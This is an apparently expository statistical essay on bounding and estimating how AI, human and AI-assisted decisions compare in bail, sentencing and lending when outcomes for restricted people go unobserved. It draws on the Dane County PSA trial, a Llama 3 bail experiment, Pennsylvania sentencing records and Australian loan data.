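Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the bounds to four alternatives to a judge's own decisions: following the PSA's recommendations, following a language model, never requiring cash bail, and following a risk tool in Pennsylvania sentencing. The first two are harsher than the judge, and the bounds show that they would lead to unnecessary cash bail more often. The other two are more lenient, and the evidence about them is weaker.

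### Estimating the shares

The formulas for the bounds use exact shares, such as the share of cases in which the AI and the human both release and the outcome is bad. A trial can only estimate these shares. The simplest estimates come from counting cases in each arm, but Ben-Michael and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines the counts with predictions for every case.

One model predicts the probability that the judge releases the person, given the study arm, the recommendation and the recorded characteristics. Another predicts the probability that a released person has a bad outcome. Multiplying the two gives the predicted probability of a release followed by a bad outcome. To estimate the share for one arm, the estimator starts with this prediction for every case in both arms. Only for cases in that arm, it then adds the actual result minus the prediction, with this difference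 divided by the probability of being in that arm.

Suppose the models predict that a certain kind of arrestee has a 90 per cent chance of release and, if released, a 20 per cent chance of a new arrest. The predicted chance of both is then 18 per cent, but the true figure is 25 per cent. Half of these arrestees are in the arm in question. Their average correction is 7 points divided by one half, or 14 points, and the others get no correction. The average correction over everyone is therefore 7 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 25 per cent even though the prediction was wrong.

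The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. In a randomised trial, the researchers set the assignment probabilities. With historical records, they would have to estimate the probabilities and could get both those and the predictions wrong.

The aihuman package computes the bounds in R. In *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Shin fits the models with 1,000 small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. According to the help page *compute_bounds_aipw* (2025), the package's function returns a lower and an upper bound for false negatives, false positives and total loss, with a standard error for each. To evaluate a different algorithm, a researcher replaces one column of recommendations.

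### Why choosing the wrong arm widens the interval

With two arms, the estimator must also choose which arm gives the tighter limit for each kind of case. Let f(x) be the share of bad releases in the other arm minus the share in the arm being compared, among people with characteristics x whom the AI would release. The other arm gives the tighter lower limit when f(x) is positive. The models can get the sign of f(x) wrong, and the table shows the effect of these errors.

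| True value of f(x) | Right choice adds to the lower limit | Wrong choice adds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 4 points | 0 points | −4 points |
| −4 points | 0 points | −4 points | −4 points |

Either way, the lower bound comes out too low. For the upper bound, the models are used to judge which share of harmless releases is larger, and the formula subtracts that share. If the judgment is wrong, the formula subtracts too little and the upper bound comes out too high. Both mistakes make the interval too wide on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues warn only that systematic mistakes cause bias, but the direction of the bias follows from their proof.

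This holds only if researchers choose the arm with one set of cases and measure the share with another, which is the purpose of cross-fitting. Otherwise, chance could inflate the share in the chosen arm and make the interval too narrow.

The size of the error depends on how often the two arms give nearly the same limit. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this with a margin condition:

Pr(|f(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C × t^α

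C and α are positive constants, and the same condition applies to harmless releases. A large α means that close calls between the arms are rare. If the models' predictions are off by at most δ, they can lead to a wrong choice only where the true difference is at most a small multiple of δ. Each wrong choice then adds an error of at most that size, and the share of cases where one can occur is at most proportional to δ^α. The total error is therefore at most proportional to δ^(1+α). With α = 1, halving δ cuts this limit to a quarter.

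The standard errors are reliable only if this error shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With α = 1, the prediction error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a fairly mild requirement. Randomisation does not remove this requirement, because knowing the assignment probabilities doesn't tell researchers which arm gives the better limit. Taken literally, the condition also rules out groups in which the printout changes nothing and the arms tie exactly. Such ties should do little harm, since either choice gives the same limit.

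### Two sources of width

The confidence interval, which adds 1.645 standard errors at each end, follows a method that Guido Imbens and Charles Manski published in 2004. Its total length is

(1 + ℓ) × (hidden share) + 1.645 × (sum of the two standard errors)

The hidden share is the fraction of all cases that the AI would release and whose outcomes cannot be determined from either arm. Adding more cases of the same kind shrinks only the second term, and halving that term requires four times as many cases.

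### Carrying out the PSA's recommendations

Three of the four applications use the interim data from Dane County, which cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Greiner and colleagues estimate that the first year's data contain roughly 20 per cent of the information that the trial would eventually produce. In the manual for the aihuman package, Imai and colleagues write that they use the data only to illustrate methods, "not to draw substantive conclusions". But the abstract of the journal article states without qualification that replacing the judge with either algorithm gives worse results.

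The agreement tables for the two arms are as follows:

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Human-alone arm | Human-with-AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| PSA restricts, judge releases | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA releases, judge restricts | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both restrict | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The PSA recommends cash bail for about 36 per cent of arrestees, while the judge alone required it for 25 per cent. Observed disagreements outnumber unobserved ones by more than two to one in both arms, so the data could in principle settle the comparison.

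Shin reports the estimated bounds for new criminal activity. In the table, each upper bound for misclassification is the sum of the upper bounds for the two kinds of error.

| Difference, in percentage points | PSA-alone minus human-alone | PSA-alone minus human-with-AI |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| False positives | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| All misclassified cases (ℓ = 1) | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

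If the PSA decided alone, about 11 more people in every 100 would face cash bail than if the judge decided alone. In the case most favourable to the PSA, about 4 of those 11 would have been arrested again if released on a signature bond, and about 7 would not. In the least favourable case, 13 more people per 100 would face cash bail needlessly (false positives), and 2 more would be released and then arrested again (false negatives). The increase in false positives is statistically significant, but the difference in false negatives is not.

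The result for all errors together is less certain. With ℓ = 1, the estimated interval lies entirely above zero, but its lower end is not significantly above zero. PSA-alone decisions are less accurate than human decisions, according to one of the article's headings, but for the whole sample the article establishes this for false positives and not for total errors.

#### At which loss ratios is the judge better?

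From the estimates above, the lower bound on the risk difference is −4.0 + 6.7ℓ points, which is positive when ℓ is above about 0.6. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it becomes statistically significant only when ℓ reaches 1.78, so a needless cash bail must count as nearly twice as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. They describe the loss from a false positive as "about the same as or greater than" that from a false negative, which understates this threshold.

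If the estimated bounds are right, a larger sample could eventually show that the judge is better at any ratio between 0.6 and 1.78. Below 0.6, the hidden outcomes would leave the comparison unresolved no matter how many cases the county collected.

At ℓ = 1.78, the estimated bounds are about 8 and 25 points, so the hidden outcomes account for almost 17 points of width. The lower bound is only just significant, so 1.645 times its standard error must also be about 8 points. If the upper bound is about equally uncertain, the confidence interval is about 33 points long, and half of that comes from sampling. Data from all 30 months of the trial would include about two and a half times as many cases, which would reduce the sampling part from 16 points to about 10 but leave the other 17 points unchanged.

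The PSA-alone system is not preferred at any loss ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested, because the upper bound, 2.0 + 12.7ℓ points, is positive for every ℓ. Even at a very low ℓ, preferring the PSA would require evidence that it makes fewer false negatives than the judge, but the interval for the difference in false negatives includes zero. At low loss ratios, the comparison is therefore unsettled and does not show that the judge is better.

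The pattern of disagreement between the judge and the PSA explains why the data were so unlikely to show that the PSA was better. Together with the agreement table, the bounds imply that roughly 19 to 36 per cent of the people whom the judge released against the recommendation were arrested again. With ℓ = 1 and only the human-alone arm, about 73 per cent would have had to be arrested again before the data could show a PSA advantage. These figures are consistent with what Danser and colleagues suspected from the full trial, that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County.

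#### What the second arm contributed

With ℓ = 1, the interval would be 18.9 points long using only the human-alone arm and 14.8 points long using only the human-with-AI arm. Using both arms and the recorded characteristics shortens it to 12.0 points, which is a useful gain given that the printout changed few decisions.

The comparison with the human-with-AI system is less favourable to the human. Both ends of its interval for misclassification are about 4 points lower than in the comparison with the human-alone system. This gap is the estimated effect of the printout on the judge, whose misclassification rate was 4.2 percentage points higher with it than without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the printout helped. Because of the gap, the lower bound for PSA-alone minus human-with-AI is positive only when ℓ is above about 1.4, even before allowing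 for sampling error.

#### Other groups and outcomes

The increase in false positives is also significant for non-white arrestees and for men. For non-white arrestees, the PSA-alone system also has a significantly higher misclassification rate. The results for white arrestees and for women don't show, at any loss ratio, whether the judge or the PSA is better. Women make up only 21 per cent of the sample, so the result for them may reflect too few cases. There are slightly more white arrestees than non-white ones, so sample size doesn't explain the result for white arrestees. Still, a significant result in one group and not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ.

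The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers missed court dates and new violent criminal activity, which the main text of the journal version leaves out:

| Bad outcome | Share of arrestees | Judge alone significantly better than PSA-alone if |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | ℓ ≥ 1.63 |
| New criminal activity | 25% | ℓ ≥ 1.78 |
| New violent criminal activity | 5% | ℓ ≥ 0.35 |

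The threshold is lowest for violent crime because few of the people whom the judge released against the PSA's recommendation went on to commit a violent offence. By this measure, nearly all of the PSA's extra recommendations for cash bail were unnecessary.

But this scoring method penalizes any system that can require cash bail for more than one reason. The PSA may recommend cash bail because someone is likely to miss court. If that person would miss court but not be arrested again, the analysis of new criminal activity counts the recommendation as a false positive. The same applies to the judge's decisions, but it affects the PSA more because the PSA restricts more people. An analysis that counted any of the three outcomes as bad would be fairer to both.

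### Asking Llama 3

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3 to decide the same cases. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge and gave it 12 characteristics of each arrestee, taken from the PSA's inputs. They instructed it to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and cash bail if the risks of a missed court date, new criminal activity or new violent criminal activity were too high. They also required a one-digit answer followed by a detailed explanation.

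Llama 3 would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge alone, overall and in every subgroup. Its overall misclassification rate was also higher. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. In the preprint, the false-positive result holds for all three outcomes.

This result follows the same pattern as the PSA's. Llama 3 recommended cash bail more often than the judge demanded it, so many of its disagreements with the judge involved people released on a signature bond, whose behaviour was recorded. The package by Imai and colleagues includes Llama 3's recommendations for all 1,891 cases, so anyone can build the agreement table.

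Shin's code for this comparison reuses models fitted to the PSA's recommendations. That could make the estimates less precise and cause more errors in choosing an arm. But by the reasoning above, it should make the interval too wide on average, so it probably doesn't explain the finding against Llama 3.

The prompt may explain part of this result. It gives no loss ratio and doesn't define when a risk is "too high", so it leaves unclear how cautious the county wanted the model to be. It lists three risks that count in favour of cash bail and only one that counts against it. It also asks for the answer before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't improve the decision. The same model might have made more lenient decisions with a different prompt.

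Llama 3 also dates from 2024, and current language models are far more capable, so its performance is poor evidence of how they would perform. Repeating the test with a newer model would require only 1,891 new answers and no new trial. But a newer model given the same 12 characteristics would still lack the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments that the judge had.

A better model might be harder to evaluate. If both mistakes are equally bad, cash bail makes sense only for someone who is more likely than not to have a bad outcome on a signature bond. Only about a quarter of the arrestees in the data had new criminal activity, so a model that predicted the risks well might recommend cash bail for very few people. In most cases where it disagreed with the judge, the outcome under its recommendation would then be unobserved.

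### Never demanding cash bail

The third application considers a rule that releases everyone. The judge alone demanded cash bail from 25.2 per cent of arrestees. The rule would have released all of them, but their outcomes under release were not observed, so the human-alone arm by itself could not settle the comparison at any loss ratio.

Using data from both arms, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for all arrestees together, never demanding cash bail is better than the judge alone when a false positive (needless cash bail) is at least roughly twice as bad as a false negative (a release followed by a new arrest). For non-white arrestees, the rule is better if ℓ, the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative, is at least 1.87. The judge is better if ℓ is at most 0.092, which means a false negative is at least about 11 times as bad as a false positive. Between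 these thresholds, the comparison is ambiguous. The results for men are similar.

These thresholds correspond to shares of the people whom the judge restricted. At ℓ = 1.87, releasing everyone is better than following the judge's decisions if more than 35 per cent of those people would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. At ℓ = 0.092, the judge's decisions are better if more than 8 per cent of them would have been arrested again. Both conditions could easily be true at once. It is surprising that the trial could establish the first one, because its only evidence about people restricted in one arm comes from similar people released in the other.

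For all arrestees at ℓ = 2, the trial would have to show that at least a third of the restricted people, or 8.4 per 100 arrestees, were harmless. The PSA comparison gives a rough idea of how much the two arms can establish. Among the 9.4 per 100 whom the judge restricted and the PSA would release, the two arms establish the outcomes of only about 3.4, counting both good and bad outcomes. The trial would therefore have to find at least 5 more harmless people among the 15.8 per 100 whom the judge and the PSA would both restrict. But among people for whom the PSA recommends cash bail, the judge released fewer with the printout than without it.

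The figures can still be consistent if the printout made the judge much more lenient towards some of these people and much stricter towards others. Such large changes seem unlikely, because the printout raised agreement by less than 6 points. The threshold of about 2 may therefore partly reflect estimation error. It needs an independent check before a county relies on it, which the public data and code make possible.

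The measure is also somewhat biased against a rule that releases everyone, because it counts a release as a mistake even when cash bail would not have prevented the new arrest. If bail changes behaviour as rarely as Danser and colleagues estimated, many of the rule's apparent mistakes would be of this kind.

### Sentencing in Pennsylvania

The fourth application uses Pennsylvania sentencing records from a 2021 study of how people respond to risk predictions, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton. They trained a tool to predict whether an offender would be rearrested within three years, based on demographic characteristics, current charges and criminal history. Their sample contains 3,521 offenders, stratified by race, sex, age and whether they were rearrested.

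In the reanalysis, the positive decision is incarceration and the negative decision is a sentence without it. The judges never saw the tool's predictions, so all the cases belong to a single human-alone arm.

| Tool's prediction and judge's decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| No rearrest predicted, not incarcerated | 1,548 (44%) |
| Rearrest predicted, not incarcerated | 420 (12%) |
| No rearrest predicted, incarcerated | 941 (27%) |
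| Rearrest predicted, incarcerated | 612 (17%) |

If a prediction of rearrest is treated as a recommendation to incarcerate, the tool is more lenient than the judges. Observed disagreements make up 12 per cent of cases and unobserved ones 27 per cent, so a single arm could not settle the comparison in either direction. With ℓ = 1, the interval for the risk difference is about 53 percentage points long. The researchers could have known before looking at any outcomes that the interval would run from −15 points or lower to +15 points or higher, because this holds whatever happened to the 420 people in the observed disagreements.

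The supplement has a second table for these data, which breaks down rearrests by decision and by prediction, but its column headings appear to be reversed. As printed, it would mean that 32 per cent of the people the tool predicted would be rearrested were rearrested, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Reversing the headings gives a sensible result and makes the totals match the agreement table. It matters which table is wrong because, if the agreement table's headings were reversed instead, observed disagreements would outnumber unobserved ones.

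Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants had predicted rearrests for 1,022 of the offenders, with and without seeing the tool's prediction. They predicted rearrest in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with the tool's 29 per cent for the same offenders. Seeing the tool's prediction raised their agreement with it only from 62 to 64 per cent.

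Every interval in this application includes zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues see some suggestive evidence that the participants would make more false positives and fewer false negatives than the judges, with or without the tool. One would expect this from people who predict rearrest so often. But the participants were only asked whether someone had been rearrested, and a person who expects a rearrest might still not choose prison.

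The Pennsylvania sample is nearly twice as large as the Dane County one, yet with ℓ = 1 the interval for its tool is more than four times as long as the PSA's. A larger sample of the same kind would not shorten it. A second group of judges who saw the tool's predictions might have shortened it, if they had spared prison for some of the people whom the other judges sent there.

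## Which extra assumptions shorten the interval or give a single number?

To get a shorter interval from existing records, researchers have to assume something about the people whom the human restricted and the algorithm would have released. Any such assumption limits one number, the share of these unobserved disagreements that would have ended badly on a signature bond. We call this share the hidden rate, v. It equals u/c in the notation of the one-arm bounds, so

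R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(0)) = ℓb − a − ℓc + (1 + ℓ)cv

In the invented human-alone arm, a is 0.05, b is 0.15 and c is 0.09. With ℓ = 1, the AI-alone risk minus the human-alone risk is therefore 1 + 18v percentage points.

| Hidden rate v | Difference with ℓ = 1 | Difference with ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 points | −2.0 points |
| 14.8% | 3.7 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 10.0 points | 4.8 points |
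| 100% | 19.0 points | 11.5 points |

With ℓ = 1, an assumption would only help the county estimate how much better the judge is. With ℓ = 0.5, the answer depends on v. The two systems are equally good when

v = [a − ℓ(b − c)] / [(1 + ℓ)c]

which is 14.8 per cent here, or about 13 of the 90 people. A county with this loss ratio doesn't need to know v exactly. It needs a convincing reason to put v above or below 14.8 per cent.

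With the invented second arm, at least 25 of the 90 people must be bad cases, so v is at least 28 per cent without any further assumption. But many institutions have only one arm, and some trials leave v almost unrestricted even with two.

### Similar people whom the judge released

The simplest way to get a single number is to use the outcomes of released people to estimate how restricted people would have behaved if released. This requires assuming unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice was unrelated to how they would behave on a signature bond.

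If the algorithm's recommendation is the only recorded fact, v would be 18.2 per cent, because 100 of the 550 people whom both judge and algorithm released in the invented human-alone arm had a bad outcome. The difference would be 4.3 points with ℓ = 1 and 0.5 points with ℓ = 0.5. Now suppose the records also include age, and 28 per cent of the released people under 30 had a bad outcome, compared with 10 per cent of the older ones. Applying these rates to the 50 younger and 40 older people whom the judge restricted gives 18 bad outcomes among 90 people, or a hidden rate of 20 per cent.

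This assumption is hard to believe in Dane County, where the commissioner heard both lawyers and the data set leaves out what they said. It is more plausible in Utah, where, according to *Triage Score*, judges made the first bail decision from files, with no hearing. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account of the arrest, whatever they found in an optional search of criminal records, and in one arm the PSA. The researchers obtained these materials and argue that they could observe everything the judge observed.

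The Utah data also show how much can depend on such an assumption. Without the PSA, judges imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 per cent of cases and released people against it in only 5.0 per cent. Of those released against it, 17.4 per cent had new criminal activity. With ℓ = 1, these figures imply that the PSA-alone risk minus the human-alone risk is between −49 and +56 percentage points, and the second arm shortens this interval by only about a tenth.

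If the 52.7 per cent have the same rate of new criminal activity as the people whom both the judge and the PSA released, then v is 9.8 per cent. The PSA alone would then be better than the judge by 39 points, and it would be better at any loss ratio above about 0.1. For the judge to be better with ℓ = 1, v would have to exceed 47 per cent. Of the people who got cash bail against the recommendation, 14.0 per cent had new criminal activity, so a hidden rate of 47 per cent would mean that cash bail prevented more than two thirds of their new offences.

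That calculation is crude because it takes only the recommendation into account. *Triage Score* also adjusts for sex, race, age, the PSA's inputs and scores, and the text of the officer's account. To use the text, the researchers have an open-source language model reproduce each account, and they extract the numbers the model uses internally to represent it. A second neural network condenses those numbers into a few features that help predict the judge's decision and the outcome.

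With unconfoundedness, researchers can estimate the risk of all three systems separately, and they can use a richer measure than risk. *Triage Score* uses one that also takes account of what would happen under cash bail, so it can treat someone whose offence cash bail would prevent differently from someone who would offend either way. To estimate this measure, researchers must define the value of a decision as the sum of two parts, one for the outcome it leads to and one for the outcome under the alternative. If the value depended on the combination of the two outcomes, they would need to know how often each combination occurs, and no record shows both outcomes for the same person.

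If there are only two possible decisions, comparing judges with and without the PSA doesn't require unconfoundedness even on this richer measure, because the unknown parts cancel as before. With three or more decisions they generally don't cancel, so a trial that distinguishes low from high cash bail can't give an exact comparison without further assumptions.

#### How the assumption can fail

The data may lack a fact that influenced the judge's decision. The PSA's inputs summarise a criminal record, but a judge who searched the records may have noticed something the summary leaves out. The few features drawn from the officer's account may also miss the detail that made a judge hesitate.

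The opposite problem arises if judges act only on the recorded facts, and always in the same way. Any two people with the same facts would then get the same decision, so no released person could stand in for a restricted one. The method works only if judges are somewhat inconsistent, for reasons unrelated to how the arrestee would behave. The more detail researchers adjust for, the fewer comparable released people they have, which is one reason *Triage Score* condenses the text.

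Data from a two-arm trial can show that the unconfoundedness assumption is false. If released people are typical of everyone with the same recorded facts, their rate of bad outcomes should be the same in both arms. In the invented data, among people whom the judge released and the algorithm recommended releasing, the rate was 18.2 per cent in the human-alone arm and 22.3 per cent in the human-with-AI arm. With no sampling error, this difference rules out unconfoundedness given the recommendation alone. The assumption still fails when age is added, because the rates for people under 30 are 28 and 36 per cent.

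The Utah figures pass a rough version of this test. Where the judge and the PSA both favoured release, the rates were 9.8 per cent without the PSA and 11.8 per cent with it. Where only the judge favoured release, the rates were 17.4 per cent without the PSA and 15.9 per cent with it. Either gap could easily be due to chance, but with a few hundred released people in each group, the test would not detect a moderate failure of the assumption.

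### Lenient and strict judges

If cases are assigned to judges at random, the defendants a lenient judge releases can show how those a strict judge restricts might have behaved if released. This holds even if judges make mistakes or act on unrecorded facts. But each judge must receive the same mix of people and affect their later behaviour only through the bail decision.

Two bail studies use judges in this way: *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. The second examines judges who override an algorithm's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider that study the closest to their own work because it compares AI-assisted judges with the algorithm itself.

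*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes how to use random assignment to derive bounds. Suppose three judges with equal caseloads produced the results of the invented human-alone arm. The table shows what each judge would do with the 640 people per 1,000 whom the algorithm would release.

| Judge | Released, bad / harmless | Restricted | Possible bad outcomes among the 640 |
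|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 / 410 | 160 | 70 to 230 |
| Middle | 95 / 455 | 90 | 95 to 185 |
| Lenient | 135 / 485 | 20 | 135 to 155 |

Because the three groups are alike, the true number of bad cases must lie in all three ranges, which means between 135 and 155. The judges released 100 bad cases on average, so between 35 and 55 of the 90 hidden outcomes are bad. The bad rate among hidden outcomes is therefore between 39 and 61 per cent, and the difference is between 8 and 12 points with ℓ = 1. If the three ranges had no number in common, the groups could not be alike.

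A single number requires extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone. The lenient judge releases 70 more people than the middle judge, and 40 of those releases end badly. If the last 20 people are as risky as those 70, about 146 of the 640 are bad cases and the difference is about 10 points. According to Rambachan and colleagues, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull extrapolate across judges similarly. The extrapolation is fairly safe here because the lenient judge releases 97 per cent of the group. If the most lenient judge released only half, the answer would depend mostly on the shape of the curve the researcher chose.

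#### The printout as a second judge

The second arm of a trial shortens the bounds because a judge with a printout and the same judge without one can be treated as two different judges. In Utah, among people the PSA recommended releasing, it raised the share released from 20 to 28 per cent. Releases that ended in new criminal activity rose from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of the same group. About 17 per cent of the additional releases therefore ended in new criminal activity, give or take 10 points for sampling error. This is higher than the 9.8 per cent among people whom judges released without the PSA, as expected if judges release the safest people first, but far below 47 per cent.

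The 17 per cent figure depends on monotonicity, the assumption that the PSA never led a judge to restrict someone in this group whom the judge would otherwise have released. The figure also applies only to people for whom the PSA changed the judge's decision. Judges would have restricted most of the others with or without the PSA, and those people may be riskier.

Many studies of judges also rely on monotonicity because they estimate effects with two-stage least squares, a standard method when people don't fully follow their random assignment. Rambachan and colleagues consider monotonicity particularly unlikely in comparisons between decision-makers. For example, a judge who is strict overall might still be lenient about drug charges. Neither the bounds in the table above nor those of Ben-Michael and colleagues require monotonicity.

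The assumption that judges affect behaviour only through bail is also doubtful, since a strict judge may order closer supervision too. This approach would not work in Dane County, because one commissioner heard nearly every case.

### A limit on what the records leave out

Researchers can state how much unrecorded facts might matter, instead of assuming that they don't. Let g be the bad rate among released people with the same recorded facts. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the hidden rate lies between a lower and an upper multiple of g. If both multipliers are 1, this is unconfoundedness. If the multipliers allow any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, the result is the assumption-free interval.

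In the invented human-alone arm, g is 18.2 per cent for people the algorithm would release. The table's upper multiplier is Γ and its lower multiplier is 1/Γ.

| Γ | Hidden rate | Difference with ℓ = 1 | Difference with ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 | 12 to 27% | 3.2 to 5.9 points | −0.4 to 1.7 points |
| 2 | 9 to 36% | 2.6 to 7.5 points | −0.8 to 2.9 points |
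| 3 | 6 to 55% | 2.1 to 10.8 points | −1.2 to 5.4 points |

With ℓ = 0.5, the judge is better only when Γ is below about 1.2. The value at which a conclusion stops holding is often more useful than the interval for any one Γ, because readers can judge whether it is plausible. In the crude Utah calculation with ℓ = 1, the restricted people would have to be 4.8 times as likely to offend as the released ones before the judge became better, and an unrecorded fact would have to be remarkably informative to produce that difference.

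#### Loans in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0 per cent of those defaulted within five months. The other two thirds have no repayment record because the bank refused the loan or the applicant turned down the offer.

The researchers built a credit score from the funded loans and measured its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome. Assuming unconfoundedness, meaning that unfunded applicants would default as often as similar funded ones, the error was 0.143. When they allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182. These errors are strangely large for loans that rarely default, since predicting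 2 per cent for everyone would give an error of about 0.02. Comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the error values themselves.

Assuming unconfoundedness, the score was less accurate for poorer applicants, with an error of 0.169 for those below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. Apart from sampling error, the gap remains certain until the upper multiplier reaches 1.69, when the two groups' intervals begin to overlap. With a larger multiplier, the gap may or may not exist.

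The choice of multiplier also affects who gets credit. The researchers built a second score that assumed the highest default risk possible with a multiplier of 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to that score would change the decision for 10.1 per cent of all applications.

#### Where the limit comes from

The main objection is that the records don't provide an upper limit for Γ. A bank manager may have a sense of how much riskier refused applicants are, but that too is based only on seeing accepted applicants. Some other methods limit how strongly unrecorded facts influenced the decision, rather than how much outcomes differ. Rambachan and colleagues think limits on that influence are harder to reason about when people made the decisions, and they show how to translate them into multiples of g.

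Data from a second arm can at least show that a proposed limit is too small. In the invented trial, v must be at least 28 per cent, about 1.5 times g, so a Γ of 1.2 would be too small.

Researchers can sometimes replace the guess with a stand-in outcome. A bank may know whether a refused applicant defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. If the stand-in matches the real outcome for 95 per cent of accepted people, and researchers assume that it does so for refused people too, the hidden rate lies within 5 points of the stand-in's rate. If the invented county had such a stand-in, with a rate of 20 per cent, v would be between 15 and 25 per cent, which is just enough to favour the judge with ℓ = 0.5. But a stand-in could easily be less accurate for refused people, and the bank's own loan records would not show this.

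### Restricted people as the riskier group

A fourth approach assumes only a direction. Judges try to restrict risky people, so it seems reasonable that those they restrict are at least as risky as similar people they release. Then v is at least g, and the one-arm bounds become

ℓb − a − ℓc + (1 + ℓ)cg ≤ R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(0)) ≤ ℓb − a + c

The upper bound does not change, and the lower bound rises by (1 + ℓ)cg. In the invented human-alone arm, the interval narrows from [1, 19] to [4.3, 19] points with ℓ = 1, and from [−2, 11.5] to [0.5, 11.5] points with ℓ = 0.5. The judge is now better whenever ℓ is above (a − cg)/(b − c + cg), which is about 0.44 here. The threshold was 0.83 before.

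Under this assumption, unlike in the assumption-free case, recorded characteristics can help even with one arm. If the assumption holds within each age group, at least 28 per cent of the younger restricted people and at least 10 per cent of the older ones are bad cases, which raises the lower bound with ℓ = 1 from 4.3 to 4.6 points.

The assumption helps more when there is a second arm. It implies that the people released in either arm can't have a higher bad rate than the whole group of 640 whom the algorithm would release. The group's rate is therefore at least 22.3 per cent, the higher of the two arms' rates. At least 143 of the 640 are bad cases, instead of the 125 that follow from the two arms alone, and the interval with ℓ = 1 shortens from 6–19 points to 9.6–19 points. If the higher rate had implied more than 190 bad cases, the most that the human-alone arm allows, the data would have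 contradicted the assumption.

Because this assumption only raises the lower bound, it can help show that the human is better but never that the AI is. Using it means assuming that the judge has some skill. It also fails if people go without a release or a loan for reasons unrelated to risk. Rambachan and colleagues make the same assumption throughout the loan study by setting their lower multiplier at 1, but they note that applicants may decline an offer because another lender made a better one. Such applicants could well be safer than those who accept. In bail, a judge may demand cash because the charge is serious, even if the defendant is unlikely to offend again.

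#### A restriction that favours the algorithm

To show that the AI is better, researchers need an upper limit on v. They could assume that the people only the judge would restrict are no riskier than the people only the algorithm would restrict. The hidden rate is then at most p, the bad rate among observed disagreements, and the upper bound becomes

(ℓb − a)(1 − k)

where k is again the number of unobserved disagreements per observed one. In Utah, k is about 10.5. With ℓ = 1, the PSA alone would then be better than the judge by at least 31 points, although the assumption-free bounds could say nothing about so lenient an algorithm.

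This assumes that the algorithm sorts people at least as well as the judge in the cases where they disagree, which is most of what the comparison was meant to find out. The assumption is false in the invented data, where p is 25 per cent and the second arm shows that v is at least 28 per cent.

### Ruling out an algorithm without knowing the hidden rate

Some questions can be answered even when the risk difference can't be determined. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an algorithm already in use is efficient. It is inefficient if another algorithm could be at least as accurate for each of two groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The efficient algorithms form the frontier. Whether an algorithm is efficient matters to courts and regulators because American employment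 law can forbid a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer as well.

The missing information is again a hidden rate, but this rate can differ by group and by combination of recorded facts. Liu and colleagues analyse the problem under two assumptions about why outcomes are missing.

If nothing is known about why outcomes are missing, each hidden rate can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. To test whether the existing algorithm is inefficient, it is enough to check the case most favourable to it, in which it was right about every missing outcome. If another algorithm still beats it there, the existing algorithm is inefficient whatever the hidden outcomes are. Liu and colleagues also show how to construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups in every case and no less fair.

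The lower end of the one-arm bounds uses the same idea, since setting v to 0 makes the algorithm right about every unobserved disagreement.

This result holds only when accuracy is the share of correct decisions (ℓ = 1) and fairness is the gap between the groups' shares of positive decisions. If researchers instead assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, which amounts to unconfoundedness, they can locate the frontier exactly for any choice of measures and estimate it with standard errors. The method compares algorithms with each other, not with a judge who knows more than the records contain. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply it to real data.

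### Which assumption to choose

The table applies each approach to the invented human-alone arm with ℓ = 0.5, where the assumption-free interval runs from −2 to 11.5 points. The row for random assignment uses the three imaginary judges.

| Approach | What one must believe | Hidden rate | Difference | Can data contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The records contain every fact that influenced both decision and outcome | 18% | 0.5 points | Yes, with a second arm or several judges, if released people's bad rates differ |
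| Random assignment to judges | Judges get the same mix of people and affect outcomes only through bail | 39 to 61% | 3.3 to 6.3 points | Yes, if the judges' ranges don't overlap |
| Limit of Γ = 2 | Restricted people are between half and twice as risky as similar released ones | 9 to 36% | −0.8 to 2.9 points | Only if the limit is too small, and not from one arm |
| Restricted people are riskier | Judges don't restrict the safer of two similar groups | 18 to 100% | 0.5 to 11.5 points | Sometimes, with a second arm or several judges |

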